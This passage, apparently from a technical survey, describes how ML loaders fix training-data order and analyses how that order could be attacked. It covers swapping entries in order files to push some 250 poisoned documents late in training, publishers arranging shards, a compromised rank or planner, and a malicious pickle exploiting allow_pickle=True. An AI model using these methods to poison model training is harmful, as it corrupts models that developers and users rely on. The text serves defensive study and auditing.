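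The method works best when each stored example becomes one training example. Packing breaks that pattern because it can put several documents in one training sequence. Developers can store the finished sequences instead, but Böther and colleagues consider that expensive and, for some data such as video, infeasible. ByteDance stores only the order in advance and decodes the video during training.

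### ByteDance's deterministic loader

Chen and colleagues presented ByteDance's loader at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in July 2026. It serves models that train on video, audio, images and text. One of the datasets in their study takes up about 6 petabytes, so rewriting it in a new order for every epoch would be impractical. The loader instead uses three kinds of files:

- Bins are binary files of 20 GB each that hold the raw examples.
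- Metadata maps give the location of each example in the bins. ByteDance's production datasets have about ten thousand map files, which total about 0.7 terabytes.
- Per-step files list the identifiers of the examples for each update, in the order in which the loader should read them.

To reshuffle the data, the software permutes the identifiers and writes new per-step files. The bins stay as they are.

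Suppose that update 5,000 includes a video clip with the identifier 81204. The loader handles it as follows:

1. It reads the per-step file for update 5,000 and finds 81204 in the list.
2. It looks up 81204 in the metadata maps, which might point to a stretch of 20 million bytes that starts 4.1 billion bytes into bin 37.
3. It reads those 20 million bytes and skips the rest of the bin.
4. The training machine's processor decodes the clip, extracts frames, crops them and converts them into an array of numbers.
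5. The array waits in memory until the update begins and then moves to the GPU.

Nearly all the loading time goes into the fourth step. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, loading took 5.35 seconds on average, of which decoding and other transformations took 5.05 seconds and reading the files about 0.02. One machine spent 41.5 seconds transforming a single 161.9 MB example. The ranks have to finish each update together, so one long video can hold up thousands of GPUs.

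### Preparing examples on the storage machines

ByteDance reduced these delays by moving much of the work to its storage machines, whose processors often ran at only 20–30% of capacity. At the start of training, the training software sends the storage system the dataset's identity and the current step. The storage machines then read the per-step files to find which examples come next. While the GPUs compute one update, the storage machines decode and crop the examples for the next. If a storage machine becomes too busy, for example above 80% processor use, it sends the raw bytes and the training machine transforms them.

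Decoding everything before training would have avoided the delays too, but decoded video takes up more than 40 times as much space. ByteDance would also have had to regenerate the data whenever engineers changed the crop size or the number of frames.

In ByteDance's production environment, the new arrangement cut the time training spent stalled on slow transformations by 63.2%. The share of the GPUs' theoretical computing speed that training used rose by a relative 10.8%. These are the company's own measurements, and Chen and colleagues caution that the method needs spare processors close to the data, which cloud storage services may not offer. The gain came from moving the transformations, which the order file made possible by specifying what the storage machines should prepare. Chen and colleagues do not measure how much time precomputed shuffling saves by itself.

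### The index arrays in Megatron-LM

Megatron-LM also computes its order in advance, but it stores the packing as well. NVIDIA's *datasets package*, part of the documentation, describes three arrays for each source of text:

- The document index is a shuffled list of documents.
- The sample index gives the point in that list where each fixed-length sequence begins.
- The shuffle index gives the order in which the model receives the sequences.

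The documentation's sample arrays show how the document, sample and shuffle indexes work together. Sequences are 1,024 tokens long, and the document index begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8. The shuffle index begins with 4, so the model first receives sequence 4. According to the sample index, that sequence starts at token 300 of the document in position 5 of the document index and ends just before token 24 of the document in position 6, counting from zero. Those positions hold documents 5 and 8, so the model receives the last 1,000 tokens of document 5, which is 1,300 tokens long, followed by the first 24 tokens of document 8.

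Document 8 appears twice before any other document because Megatron-LM can shuffle the copies for several epochs together. When a run combines several sources, the software adds two more arrays, one for the source at each position and one for the sequence's number within that source. It fills each position from the source furthest behind its intended share. With weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the first four sequences come from sources 0, 1, 2 and 0.

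The first rank writes the arrays to a cache directory, and the other ranks read them from there. According to *Megaton-LM Training Large Models Practical Guide 1* (2025), a tutorial, the arrays depend on the seed, the number of training sequences, the weights of the sources and the split between training and test data. Later runs with the same settings can reuse the arrays, which the software identifies by a hash, a short fingerprint, in the file names. The hash is computed from the dataset's settings, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.megatron.gpt_dataset*, which documents a related version of the code. Altering the arrays would therefore not change the hash.

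By default, the code in NVIDIA's *megatron gpt dataset* (2023) caches its order arrays in a folder under the dataset's own path. This copy comes from MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's adaptation of Megatron-LM, so NVIDIA's current code may differ. The code reuses the arrays if all three exist along with a text file describing the settings, but it doesn't read the description or calculate a checksum. It checks the contents only for negative document positions in the sample index, which it rejects. For large runs, NVIDIA's documentation also offers a fast-loading option that removes "file check assertions" from startup.

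MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, has a similar loader with a partial safeguard. The loader includes a fingerprint of the documents' lengths in the cache name, so that it doesn't silently reuse old arrays when the data at a path changes. This catches many outdated files, but it would not catch an edit to an array.

### The order file in OLMo-core

OLMo-core, the training library for the open OLMo models, uses a simpler file. Its standard loader treats the tokenized text as numbered sequences of equal length, so each epoch needs only a single array of sequence numbers. *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* builds the file name from the dataset's size, the epoch and the seed, producing names such as `global_indices_dataset_size1000000_epoch1_seed42_v1.npy`. If a file with the expected name exists, the loader uses it and writes a line to the log. Otherwise it computes the order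 and saves it.

The loader seeds each shuffle with the sum of the seed and the epoch number. For a dataset of a given size, the second epoch with seed 42 therefore has the same order as the first epoch with seed 43. Two ten-epoch runs with these seeds would share nine of their ten shuffles. Ten-epoch runs with seeds at least ten apart would share none.

OLMo-core's checkpoints record the seed and a fingerprint of the dataset, but no hash of the order file. If the dataset fingerprint has changed when a run resumes, the loader normally stops with an error, although an engineer can override this.

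| | Megatron-LM (MindSpeed copy) | OLMo-core (standard loader) |
|---|---|---|
| What the files contain | Three arrays per source, plus two for a blend | One array of sequence numbers per epoch |
| Where they are | A cache directory that all ranks read | The working directory, which may be on each machine's own disk |
| When the loader reuses them | Files exist for a hash of the same settings | A file exists for the same dataset size, epoch and seed |
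| Checks on the order | No checksum; rejects negative document positions | No checksum |

### What an attacker could do with write access

None of these sources reports tampering with an order file. The attacks described here are inferred from how the files work, and their effect on a large model is untested.

An order file is tiny compared with the data it orders. In OLMo-core, each entry takes four bytes, so a billion sequences need a 4 GB order file, while their text takes up about 16 terabytes if each sequence has 4,096 tokens of four bytes each. A small edit to the file can also move more poisoned documents to the last half of the data than a long seed search can. With 250 poisoned documents, the best of all $2^{32}$ seeds would put about 174 there. If each document fits in one sequence, an attacker with write access to the order file could put all 250 there by swapping about 125 pairs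 of entries, which changes at most 1,000 bytes.

After such a swap, the dataset's checksums still match because the text is unchanged. Each sequence still appears once, and the order file stays the same size. The seed and the dataset fingerprint in OLMo-core's checkpoint would also match. An attacker who made the change partway through a run must swap only entries that the loader had not yet reached. Otherwise, the model would train on some sequences twice and others not at all.

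The attacker could also sort the entire dataset, either by source or by loss, after scoring the examples with another model.

An attacker who can edit the file can repeat or omit sequences as well as reorder them. If the attacker replaced the entry for sequence 17 with a second entry for sequence 42, OLMo-core's loader would use sequence 42 twice and leave out 17, which is a form of batch replacement. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors in small image models this way, but they needed the model's current parameters, which an attacker who writes the file before training does not have. Someone who can read a recent checkpoint and edit the entries not yet used would come closer to the conditions of that experiment.

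In Megatron-LM, the shuffle index is easier to edit than the document index. An attacker can swap two entries in the shuffle index without affecting anything else. Swapping two documents of different lengths in the document index could leave some sequences too short or too long, because the stored cut points are based on the original lengths. The MindSpeed copy fills short sequences with padding, but a sequence that is too long would probably cause an error.

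An attacker could also alter ByteDance's metadata maps. Exchanging the locations for identifiers 17 and 42 would swap the two examples without changing the per-step files or the bins. Hashing only the per-step files would not detect the swap, so engineers would need to hash the maps too. Changing a video's length in the maps could cut the video short, so the model would receive different content even though the stored video was unchanged. Chen and colleagues do not describe any integrity checks on these files, though ByteDance may have them.

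In the MindSpeed copy of Megatron-LM, an attacker with write access to the cache could not only control the data order but also replace an array with a malicious pickle and run code on every machine that opened it. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and loading a pickle can run code hidden inside it. The copy loads its arrays with `allow_pickle=True`, so NumPy treats a file that lacks the usual array header as a pickle. An older version of the Megatron code, hosted by the US research laboratory ORNL, has the same setting. OLMo-core avoids this risk by reading its order file as plain numbers.

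### One copy or many

In Megatron-LM, ranks share cached order arrays, so an attacker who alters them before training starts can change the order for every rank. Building the cache ahead of time gives an attacker more time to do this and may add another machine with write access. *Add tools/prepare_cache.py for offline GPT dataset cache preparation* (asolergi-nv, 2026) proposed building the arrays on a machine without GPUs. This saves GPU time, but the order then also depends on that machine's security.

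The MindSpeed copy leaves the arrays on disk and looks up entries as training needs them. Depending on how the file system caches data, an edit during the run could therefore affect sequences that the model has not yet reached, even if the engineers verified the file at startup.

With OLMo-core, each machine can keep its own copy of the order file. If eight machines with equal numbers of GPUs share a run and someone alters the copy on one of them, the change affects only that machine's eighth of each global batch. The attacker can keep the attack order-only by swapping entries within that eighth. Comparing the eight copies would reveal the change unless the attacker had altered all of them in the same way.

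Systems that compute the order during training have no order file to edit, so an attacker has to change the code, the settings or the loader's saved state. Engineers who want to inspect the order in advance have to reconstruct it.

### What read access reveals

Anyone who can read the order file can see which examples are still to come and when. They do not need the shuffling code, as someone with only the seed would, and they can also see orders that engineers arranged by hand. To find out what a number in the list refers to, they need the dataset or a map such as ByteDance's.

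ByteDance's storage machines both read the order file and prepare the examples, so an operator who controlled one of them could use the order to time an attack on the content. The operator could wait until a certain clip was due near the end of training and alter the decoded frames just before sending them. The original clip would remain intact in its bin. A checksum of the raw file could not verify the frames, because decoding and cropping change the data even when nobody interferes.

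### Auditing a fixed order

An order file gives an attacker a single place to interfere, but the developer can check it by storing a hash of the file before training and comparing the file against that hash at each restart. For ByteDance's loader, the developer would have to hash the maps as well as the per-step files.

An auditor can also check OLMo-core's order without a stored hash. The order depends only on the dataset's size, the epoch, the seed and a few settings, so the auditor can recompute it on a trusted machine and compare the two files entry by entry. The loader can also build the order in memory at startup instead of reading an old file from disk. The auditor then has to trust the code and the seed, but not the directory where the file was stored.

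If nobody can recompute an order, the auditor can still examine its structure. Counting the identifiers reveals omissions and unexpected repeats. A Megatron-LM document index that covers three epochs, for example, should contain each document three times. Comparing the mix of documents in different parts of the file can reveal a crude attack. If court judgments make up 5% of the data, they should make up about 5% of each tenth of a well-shuffled file. This test would miss the swap of 125 poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion sequences, because the proportions would barely change.

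A legitimate order may not look random. Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version of the loader could estimate each example's decoding time and mix slow and fast examples so that no machine falls behind. An auditor would need to know that rule to tell its effects from tampering. A match with a stored hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, so if an engineer wrote a hostile order and then hashed it, the file would pass every later comparison.

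## Streaming data through shuffle buffers

A loader can follow an order file only if it can jump to any example quickly. Large datasets are often kept in big files on remote storage, where jumping between examples is slow, so many loaders read each file from beginning to end and mix the examples in memory as they arrive. This mixes only examples that are near each other in the stream, so whoever arranged the files has a large influence over the data order.

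### Why loaders read files in sequence

*YOUMU* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied the performance of random access to Parquet, a common format for published text datasets. Parquet stores data in chunks that often take up hundreds of megabytes, and a program normally has to read a whole chunk to get one document. Only about 0.1% of the data it reads is then useful, and reading becomes more than 100 times slower.

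Developers can convert the files to a format that suits random access, but a JSON copy of FineWeb, a 43-terabyte collection of web text, needs about 95 terabytes of extra storage. Holding a dataset of that size in memory would take tens of terabytes of RAM.

Sequential reading avoids both problems. PyPI's *The WebDataset Format* reports that WebDataset, a library that stores examples in tar archives, reads from local drives three to ten times as fast sequentially as with random access. Streaming also lets a user start training without downloading the dataset first. But a program has to go through all the other examples in a stream to reach the last one, as Hugging Face's *Stream* explains.

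### The buffer algorithm

A shuffle buffer is a pool of examples in memory. With room for $B$ examples, it works as follows:

1. The loader fills the buffer with the first $B$ examples of the stream.
2. It draws one example at random from the buffer and passes it on.
3. It puts the next example from the stream in the empty place and returns to step 2.
4. When the stream ends, it passes on the remaining examples in random order.

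TensorFlow's *tf.data.experimental.shuffle_and_repeat* gives an example in which a two-element buffer shuffles the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the first pass produces 2, 3, 1. The first draw is always between 1 and 2, so 3 can never come first, and only four of the six possible orders can occur.

The same limit applies at any size. When the loader makes its $j$th draw, it has read $B+j-1$ examples. The example at input position $i$ can therefore come out no earlier than output

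$$\max(1,\; i-B+1)$$

The documentation of MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, illustrates this with a buffer of 1,000, whose 500th output comes from roughly the first 1,500 inputs.

Delay has no similar limit. Each draw picks a given example in the buffer with probability $1/B$, so an example waits $B$ draws on average, which brings it out close to its original position. About 37% of examples wait longer than that, and 5% wait more than three times as long. A buffer of 1,000 typically moves an example by about 1,000 places, which is a millionth of an epoch in a dataset of a billion examples.

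### What happens to 5,000 examples at the end

Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000,000 examples, the buffer holds 10,000, and the loader reads the shards in order. (Hugging Face's documentation uses the same two sizes to explain its buffer.) Someone has placed 5,000 chosen examples at the end, in positions 995,001 to 1,000,000. The earliest any of them can appear is output

$$995{,}001 - 10{,}000 + 1 = 985{,}002$$

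All 5,000 therefore land in the last 14,999 outputs and make up a third of them. They are 0.5% of the dataset, so a full shuffle would put about 75 of them there. The table shows how the result depends on buffer size.

| Buffer size | Earliest possible output | Outputs from there to the end | Share of chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 994,002 | 5,999 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 985,002 | 14,999 | 33% |
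| 100,000 | 895,002 | 104,999 | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

The chosen examples are also unevenly spread within the stretch. With a buffer of 10,000, about 1,065 of them come out while the loader is still reading the last shard. The other 3,935 or so are in the buffer when the stream ends, so they make up 39% of the final 10,000 outputs. Near the end of the epoch, a batch of 100 would contain about 39 chosen examples, compared with an average of one in every two batches after a full shuffle.

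Placing the chosen examples at the beginning has a less precise effect. They would make up half of the first few batches, but only 63% of them would come out within the first 10,000 outputs. Someone who wants a clean boundary would therefore put them at the end, where they can also influence the model more if the learning rate is still high.

The buffer also affects which examples share a batch. Two neighbours in the middle of the stream have about a 1 in 650 chance of sharing a batch of 32, compared with 1 in 32,000 after a full shuffle. If a publisher had sorted the million examples by source or difficulty, the buffer would barely change that order, and the correlation between an example's position in the files and its position in training would be above 0.999.

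A larger buffer weakens all these effects but needs more memory. For perfect shuffling, TensorFlow's documentation recommends a buffer as large as the dataset. Holding even 1% of FineWeb would take about 430 gigabytes.

### How the main loaders shuffle

The table compares four widely used loading tools. tf.data is the loading library of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and TensorFlow Datasets (TFDS) provides ready-made datasets for it. The TFDS entries come from TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism*, and the Mosaic Streaming entries come from MosaicML's *Shuffling*.

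| Loader | Default buffer | Shard order | Where the seed enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf.data with TFDS | None: the user must give a size | Stored order, unless the user sets `shuffle_files=True` | `seed` for the buffer, `shuffle_seed` for the shards |
| WebDataset | The guide suggests "something bigger, like 1000" than its sample value of 10 | Set by `shardshuffle`; the library warns users who leave it unset | The guide's examples set no seed |
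| Hugging Face datasets | 1,000 | Shuffled whenever the user calls `shuffle()` | `seed`, plus the epoch number |
| Mosaic Streaming | Blocks of at least 262,144 examples instead of a buffer | Shuffled first, if shuffling is on | `shuffle_seed`, 9176 by default, for all randomness |

Shuffling is often off by default. This is true of Mosaic Streaming and of the WebDataset reader in DALI, NVIDIA's loading library, although the reader's buffer setting defaults to 1,024. In TFDS, a user who adds a buffer but leaves `shuffle_files` off gets the same shard order in every epoch. TensorFlow's documentation advises against this for runs longer than one epoch, because the buffer is then the only source of randomness.

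Small changes in how a user calls these tools can also alter the order. In Hugging Face's library, `take` and `skip`, which select part of a dataset, fix the shard order and prevent later shuffling, so a user who wants to set aside the first thousand examples for testing has to shuffle before doing so. TFDS lets a user supply a function that puts the shards in any order. The documentation's example reverses them, so an engineer or a coding agent could move the last shard to the front with a few lines of code.

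By default, TFDS also interleaves 16 shards, reading 16 examples from each in turn. The version of ImageNet in its documentation has 1,024 shards of about 1,251 images. If someone filled one shard with chosen images, interleaving would spread them through a stretch of about 20,000 images, of which they would make up 6%. Filling all 16 shards that the loader reads together would raise that share to 100%.

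Mosaic Streaming instead plans the order before it reads the examples. It downloads small index files, shuffles the list of shards, and divides the list into buckets, by default one per machine. It then shuffles the example numbers within each bucket. The default method spreads each shard's examples over a range whose maximum size is the larger of 262,144 and 4,000,000 divided by the number of buckets. The buckets also help keep the order stable when the number of GPUs changes.

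On a single machine, the range is larger than the whole million-example dataset, so the 5,000 chosen examples could land almost anywhere. The protection weakens as the dataset grows. With a billion examples on 16 machines, each bucket holds 62.5 million examples, and the examples from any one shard stay within about 0.4% of the epoch.

Böther and colleagues take a similar approach in Zephon, which can shuffle pointers within and across shards before any program reads the data. Activeloop's *Shuffling in Dataloaders* describes another design, used in the company's Deep Lake library, that fills the buffer with randomly chosen chunks of the dataset instead of reading from the front. An example's position in the files therefore no longer limits how early it can be output, but examples stored in the same chunk still enter the buffer together.

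### What shard shuffling changes

Shuffling the shards moves a cluster of examples to a random time but does not break it up. Suppose the million examples are in 100 shards of 10,000, and the chosen 5,000 fill the second half of one shard. That shard now has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming last. If it comes somewhere in the middle, about 3,550 of the chosen examples still come out within a stretch of 15,000 outputs, or 24% of that stretch.

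If each of the 100 shards contained 50 of the chosen examples, their share would stay between about 0.3% and 0.8% throughout the run, whatever the shard order. Shard shuffling therefore works well when all the shards have similar contents, but the publisher decides what each shard contains.

Shuffling shards is also less effective when there are few of them. An Amazon reviews dataset in Hugging Face's documentation has only four, so a given shard has a 1 in 4 chance of coming last. Shard shuffling does nothing for a dataset with a single file. Hugging Face's `reshard` function reduces the problem by treating smaller sections of each file as shards, which increases the number of shards in the Amazon dataset from four to 3,600.

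Some loaders also shuffle the list of shards with a buffer, and the same limit applies to the shards. The example pipeline in the WebDataset guide puts the shard list through a shuffle step of size 100. If that step works like the buffer described above, the last of 1,024 shards cannot come before position 925, so the shard the publisher puts last is still read in the final tenth of the run.

Splitting the shards among loader workers spreads a cluster over more of the run, but some batches still contain many of its examples. In the WebDataset pipeline, each worker reads its own shards, shuffles their examples in its own buffer and assembles its own batches. If four workers share the million examples and the chosen 5,000 come at the end of one worker's stream, they appear over roughly the last 60,000 outputs of the run. One batch in four comes from that worker, and the chosen examples still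 make up about a third of those batches.

### Poor mixing in real runs

Hugging Face ran into a problem of this kind in 2025 while preparing to train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. *The Smol Training Playbook*, published by Hugging Face, says the team replaced a data loader that was slowing training. The new loader fixed the slowdown, but the loss curve became noisier.

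The team recognised the pattern from a few years earlier, when a bug had caused small spikes in the loss because the code shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch. The new loader was reading each document's sequences one after another. This did no harm with short documents, but a single long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch.

The engineers considered changing the loader to use random access, which might have needed more memory. With their reserved GPUs already idle, they instead shuffled the tokenized sequences on disk, using a different seed for each epoch. This took about an hour because every machine already had a copy of the data. After the relaunch, the loss curve was smooth. The playbook gives no figures for the spikes, and the team fixed the loader before the main run, so the case does not show whether poor mixing would have made the final model worse.

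Sequential reading caused the problem, but a shuffle buffer would have only partly fixed it. If a code file produced 500 consecutive sequences and the buffer held 1,000, the file would still supply about 39% of the data at its peak. Marin's faulty permutation was also visible in the training loss.

*YOUMU* provides the clearest measurement of how much buffer shuffling worsens a model's performance. Zhong and colleagues compared ordinary buffer shuffling with their own method, which shuffles Parquet's pages. Pages are sections of a few kilobytes inside the large chunks, so a big dataset has billions of pages to rearrange, compared with several thousand chunks. In pretraining, buffer shuffling gave a perplexity 0.3 to 0.7 higher than page shuffling, which did about as well as a full shuffle. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so at a perplexity of 20, an increase of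 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.025.

That comparison used data in the order they normally come, so a hostile arrangement could do more harm, though it might also be more visible. *How to shuffle in TensorFlow*, an essay on the blog Modern Descartes, describes the usual sign of badly shuffled data: the loss falls very low while the model adapts to one type of example, then jumps when the type changes. Engineers would probably notice this if someone had sorted a whole dataset by source, but they would be much less likely to notice a few hundred documents at the end of a file.

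### What a dataset publisher could do

A dataset publisher can influence the training order without breaking into any system, by choosing which examples go in each file and how the files are numbered. This most affects users who stream the files in order and rely on a small shuffle buffer. Hugging Face's *WebDataset* notes that datasets in this format are generally "already shuffled", and MosaicML suggests a lighter shuffle within each shard for such data. This advice is reasonable if the publisher did shuffle the data, but a user who follows it is trusting the publisher to have done so.

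For example, a publisher could put 250 poisoned documents at the end of a dataset of a billion. If the loader read the shards in order through a buffer of 1,000, all 250 would be among the last 1,249 outputs. The publisher could also put them earlier, which may work better if the learning rate falls to nearly zero, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Either way, the files' checksums would match, because the publisher would have calculated them after arranging the files.

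Shard shuffling offers less protection if the publisher can guess the seed. Hugging Face's documentation uses 42 in its example, and Mosaic Streaming defaults to 9176. A publisher who guesses correctly could put the chosen examples in whichever shard comes last. Unlike an arrangement of individual entries, this arrangement should survive filtering, because the shard order depends on the number of files, not on how many examples each contains. With Mosaic Streaming, the publisher would also have to guess the number of machines to predict the full order.

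File order can also determine which examples the model never sees. By default, Hugging Face's `interleave_datasets` stops as soon as one of the datasets it is combining runs out. If two datasets have a million examples each and the user draws 80% from one and 20% from the other, the run stops after about 1.25 million draws, having used only a quarter of the second dataset. If the loader reads that dataset in stored order, its publisher decides which quarter is used and can keep chosen examples out of training by placing them at the end.

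People who stream a published dataset straight into a training run are more exposed than large developers, who usually filter, tokenize and mix the data first and write the result to new files. If large developers shuffle thoroughly at that stage with their own seed, little of the publisher's order remains.

The evidence for harm from a hostile file order is indirect. SmolLM3's noisy loss and Marin's shuffle were accidents. Shumailov and colleagues used code that assembled the batches itself, which gives much finer control than arranging files. Their closest test to a hostile file order used single-class batches in one epoch on CIFAR-10. If someone sorted CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by class and a user streamed them through a buffer of 1,000, the class entering the buffer at the time would supply about 80% of each batch on average, so the batches would be less pure than in that test.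 The test also used a small image model, so it cannot show how much damage a sorted file would do to a large language model.

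## Distributed samplers and restarts

A large run splits each global batch among many ranks, so software must decide which rank processes which examples. In the simplest design, each rank computes its own share and no process compares the results. Newer systems often plan the shares centrally, which gives one component control over the whole data order. In both designs, the loader must resume at the right position in the data after a restart, sometimes on a different number of GPUs.

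### How PyTorch divides the data

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* contains the standard tool for this job, `DistributedSampler`. Each rank runs its own copy, which does the following at the start of an epoch:

1. It adds the epoch number to the seed and gives the sum to a new random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to put the index numbers of the whole dataset in random order.
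3. If the length of the list is not a multiple of the number of ranks, $R$, it repeats entries from the beginning until it is.
4. It keeps every $R$th entry, starting from the position that matches its own rank number.

The ranks don't need to communicate, because they all start from the same sum and compute the same list.

Suppose there are 10 examples and 4 ranks, and the shuffled order is 7, 2, 9, 0, 5, 3, 8, 1, 6, 4. The sampler repeats 7 and 2 at the end to make 12 entries, and each rank keeps three.

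| Rank | Positions in the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 7, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 | 9, 8, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11 | 0, 1, 2 |

If each rank processes one example per update, the first global batch contains 7, 2, 9 and 0, the second 5, 3, 8 and 1, and the third 6, 4, 7 and 2. The model therefore trains on 7 and 2 twice. With `drop_last=True`, the sampler would instead shorten the list to eight entries, and the model would miss 6 and 4 in that epoch. Padding or dropping affects at most $R-1$ entries when the dataset has at least $R$ examples, so it hardly matters for training on a large dataset, but an auditor who counts examples has to allow for it.

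### A default order that anyone can compute

PyTorch's distributed sampler has a default seed of 0, according to the June 2025 documentation, so everyone who keeps the default and has a dataset of the same length gets the same order. On a single machine, PyTorch's random sampler normally takes its seed from the operating system's randomness. The distributed sampler also does not use the program's global generator, so an engineer who repeats an experiment with a new program seed may get new initial parameters but the same data order.

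The training code must call `set_epoch` to pass the current epoch number to the sampler. If it never does, the number stays at 0 and every epoch has the same order. The omission raises no error, so it is easy to miss. In *Why is 'sampler.set_epoch(epoch)' needed for DistributedSampler?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user asks why some example programs make the call and others leave it out.

A missing call also helps a dataset publisher who arranges a file to suit a known seed. The arrangement normally works for only one epoch, but if the sampler's epoch number never changes, an example placed to come last will come last in every epoch.

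### What one rank can do

Each rank reads its own examples and contributes a gradient to the average. In ordinary training, the other ranks receive that gradient without a list of the examples used to compute it. The sampler checks only that its own list has the right length.

An accident could go unnoticed for the same reason. PyTorch's code assumes that every rank's copy of the dataset has the same length and order. Suppose eight ranks share a million files, but one file is missing from one rank's disk. That rank shuffles 999,999 numbers and gets an entirely different permutation, but its list still has 125,000 entries. The epoch would omit about seven eighths of the examples that rank should have processed, or 11% of the dataset, and include other examples twice. If all eight ranks used different seeds, the epoch would omit about 34% of the dataset.

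An attacker who controls the loader on one rank can do this on purpose, but the average limits the effect. With equal local batches, the gradient for an update is

$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient from rank $r$. In a run with 64 ranks, one rank has a weight of 1.6%.

A rough calculation compares the attacker's influence with chance. Let $\sigma$ be the typical deviation of one example's gradient along some direction, and $b$ the number of examples per rank. If the attacker fills the local batch with examples that all deviate by $\sigma$ in the same direction, the average moves by $\sigma/R$. Its ordinary random variation is $\sigma/\sqrt{Rb}$. After $k$ updates, the attacker's pushes have added up in proportion to $k$ and the random ones only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so the ratio is

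$$\frac{k\,\sigma/R}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma/\sqrt{Rb}} = \sqrt{\frac{kb}{R}}$$

With 64 ranks and 7 examples per rank, the attacker's push in one update is about a third of the random variation. The accumulated push equals the accumulated variation after about nine updates and is ten times as large after 900. This calculation ignores curvature and the limited supply of suitable examples. In an order-only attack, those examples run out, and the ones left for later pull the model back.

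An attacker who controls one rank also has little control over when the model sees a few poisoned documents, because only about four of 250 in the dataset would fall into a 1/64 share. If the attacker went beyond reordering and took examples from the whole dataset, they could show the model all 250 within 36 updates. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data, so a weight of 1/64 may offer less protection than it seems to. But their experiments did not involve a compromised rank.

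An attacker who also controls the rest of the rank's software could send a false gradient instead of reordering the data. The limits on what reordering can do therefore matter mainly when the attacker can reach the loader but not the training code, or when the training service checks the gradients, as some services that use untrusted outside workers might.

A component that all ranks share is a much better target. An attacker who alters the sampler in a package that every rank installs sets the order of the whole global batch. The ranks' lists would also be consistent with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

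### Central planning in MegaScale-Data

Some companies have added a shared component of this kind for efficiency. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that replaces independent loaders with central planning. This system chooses examples during training, unlike the ByteDance loader that follows per-step files.

Memory was one reason for the change. Each loader process needs its own connection, metadata and buffers for every file it reads, and a ByteDance run may read from hundreds or thousands of files. In the company's trials, these duplicates took up more than 70% of the memory used to prepare data. Several GPUs may also work on the same batch, for example when each holds some of the model's layers or processes part of a long sequence. Without coordination, each of these GPUs runs a full loader and prepares the same data.

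Independent loaders also leave some ranks with more work than others. In a language model, attention compares the tokens in a document with each other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the document's length. Attention takes 16% more computation for a sequence made of documents with 30 and 70 tokens than for one made of two 50-token documents, because $30^2+70^2=5{,}800$ and $2\times50^2=5{,}000$. In a test on eight GPUs, the heaviest microbatch (the part of a batch that a rank processes at one time) took 6.9 times as much computation as the lightest. The other ranks have to wait for the slowest, and a loader that has access to only its own share of the data cannot even out the work.

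MegaScale-Data divides the job between three kinds of program. Source Loaders read and decode the examples, by default one source each. Data Constructors assemble the batches for groups of ranks. The Planner decides what goes where:

1. A rank requests data from its Data Constructor, which passes the request to the Source Loaders.
2. The Planner collects a short description of every example waiting in the Source Loaders' buffers, including its index number, source and length.
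3. It selects examples according to the data mixture for that step.
4. It estimates how much computation each example needs and assigns the examples to ranks and microbatches so that the work is about equal.
5. The Source Loaders take the selected examples out of their buffers and send them to the Data Constructors.

The Planner also starts extra Source Loaders when a source's weight in the mixture rises. In ByteDance's tests, balancing made training up to 4.5 times as fast, and the system used up to 13.5 times less memory than existing loaders. In one test with a vision-language model, balancing cut the time per update from 37.24 to 15.91 seconds.

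Zhao and colleagues do not test any attack on the system, but its design suggests how far an attacker could get from each component.

| Compromised component | What the attacker could control | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Source Loader | Which examples from its source are available, and their content | All ranks, but usually only one source |
| Data Constructor | The batches it assembles | One group of ranks |
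| Planner | Which examples enter each batch, and their distribution among ranks | The whole run |

ByteDance runs the Planner on machines separate from the GPUs, so securing the training machines would not be enough to protect the data order. The system checks for failed deliveries, such as a transfer that lacks its end signal, but this would not catch a complete delivery of the wrong examples.

### When an example's length decides its batch

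Balancing gives dataset publishers some influence over how examples are grouped, because they control how long each example is. MegaScale-Data offers two balancing methods, one of which is greedy bin packing. A typical greedy method starts with the example that requires the most computation and adds each subsequent example to the group with the lowest total.

Suppose the method has to divide documents of 900, 800, 500, 400, 300 and 300 tokens into two groups, weighting each document by the square of its length. It puts the documents of 900, 400 and 300 tokens in one group and those of 800, 500 and 300 tokens in the other. If the publisher lengthens the 800-token document to 1,000 tokens, the method groups it with only the 400-token document. The two 300-token documents are then in the same group, although nobody edited them.

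If the groups are two ranks' shares of the same global batch, the update stays almost the same, but if they belong to different updates, the publisher has changed the data order. MegaScale-Data lets users switch off part of the reordering to keep the global batch unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues used a cautious setting, the loss closely followed that of a run without balancing. It fluctuated slightly more when several GPUs shared each long sequence, which they attributed to small numerical differences. They used ordinary data, so they didn't test what a publisher could achieve by choosing lengths on purpose.

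Sorting by length gives a publisher more control than balancing does. PyTorch's documentation illustrates custom samplers with one that sorts all examples by length and splits them into batches, shortest first. If someone trained with it unchanged, a publisher could make a document come last in every epoch by making it the longest. Two documents of the same unusual length would probably share a batch.

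Decoding time can also affect the order of examples. Böther and colleagues mention MinatoLoader, which gives up a repeatable order to keep the GPUs busy. A publisher might delay an example in this kind of loader by making it slow to decode.

### What a checkpoint records

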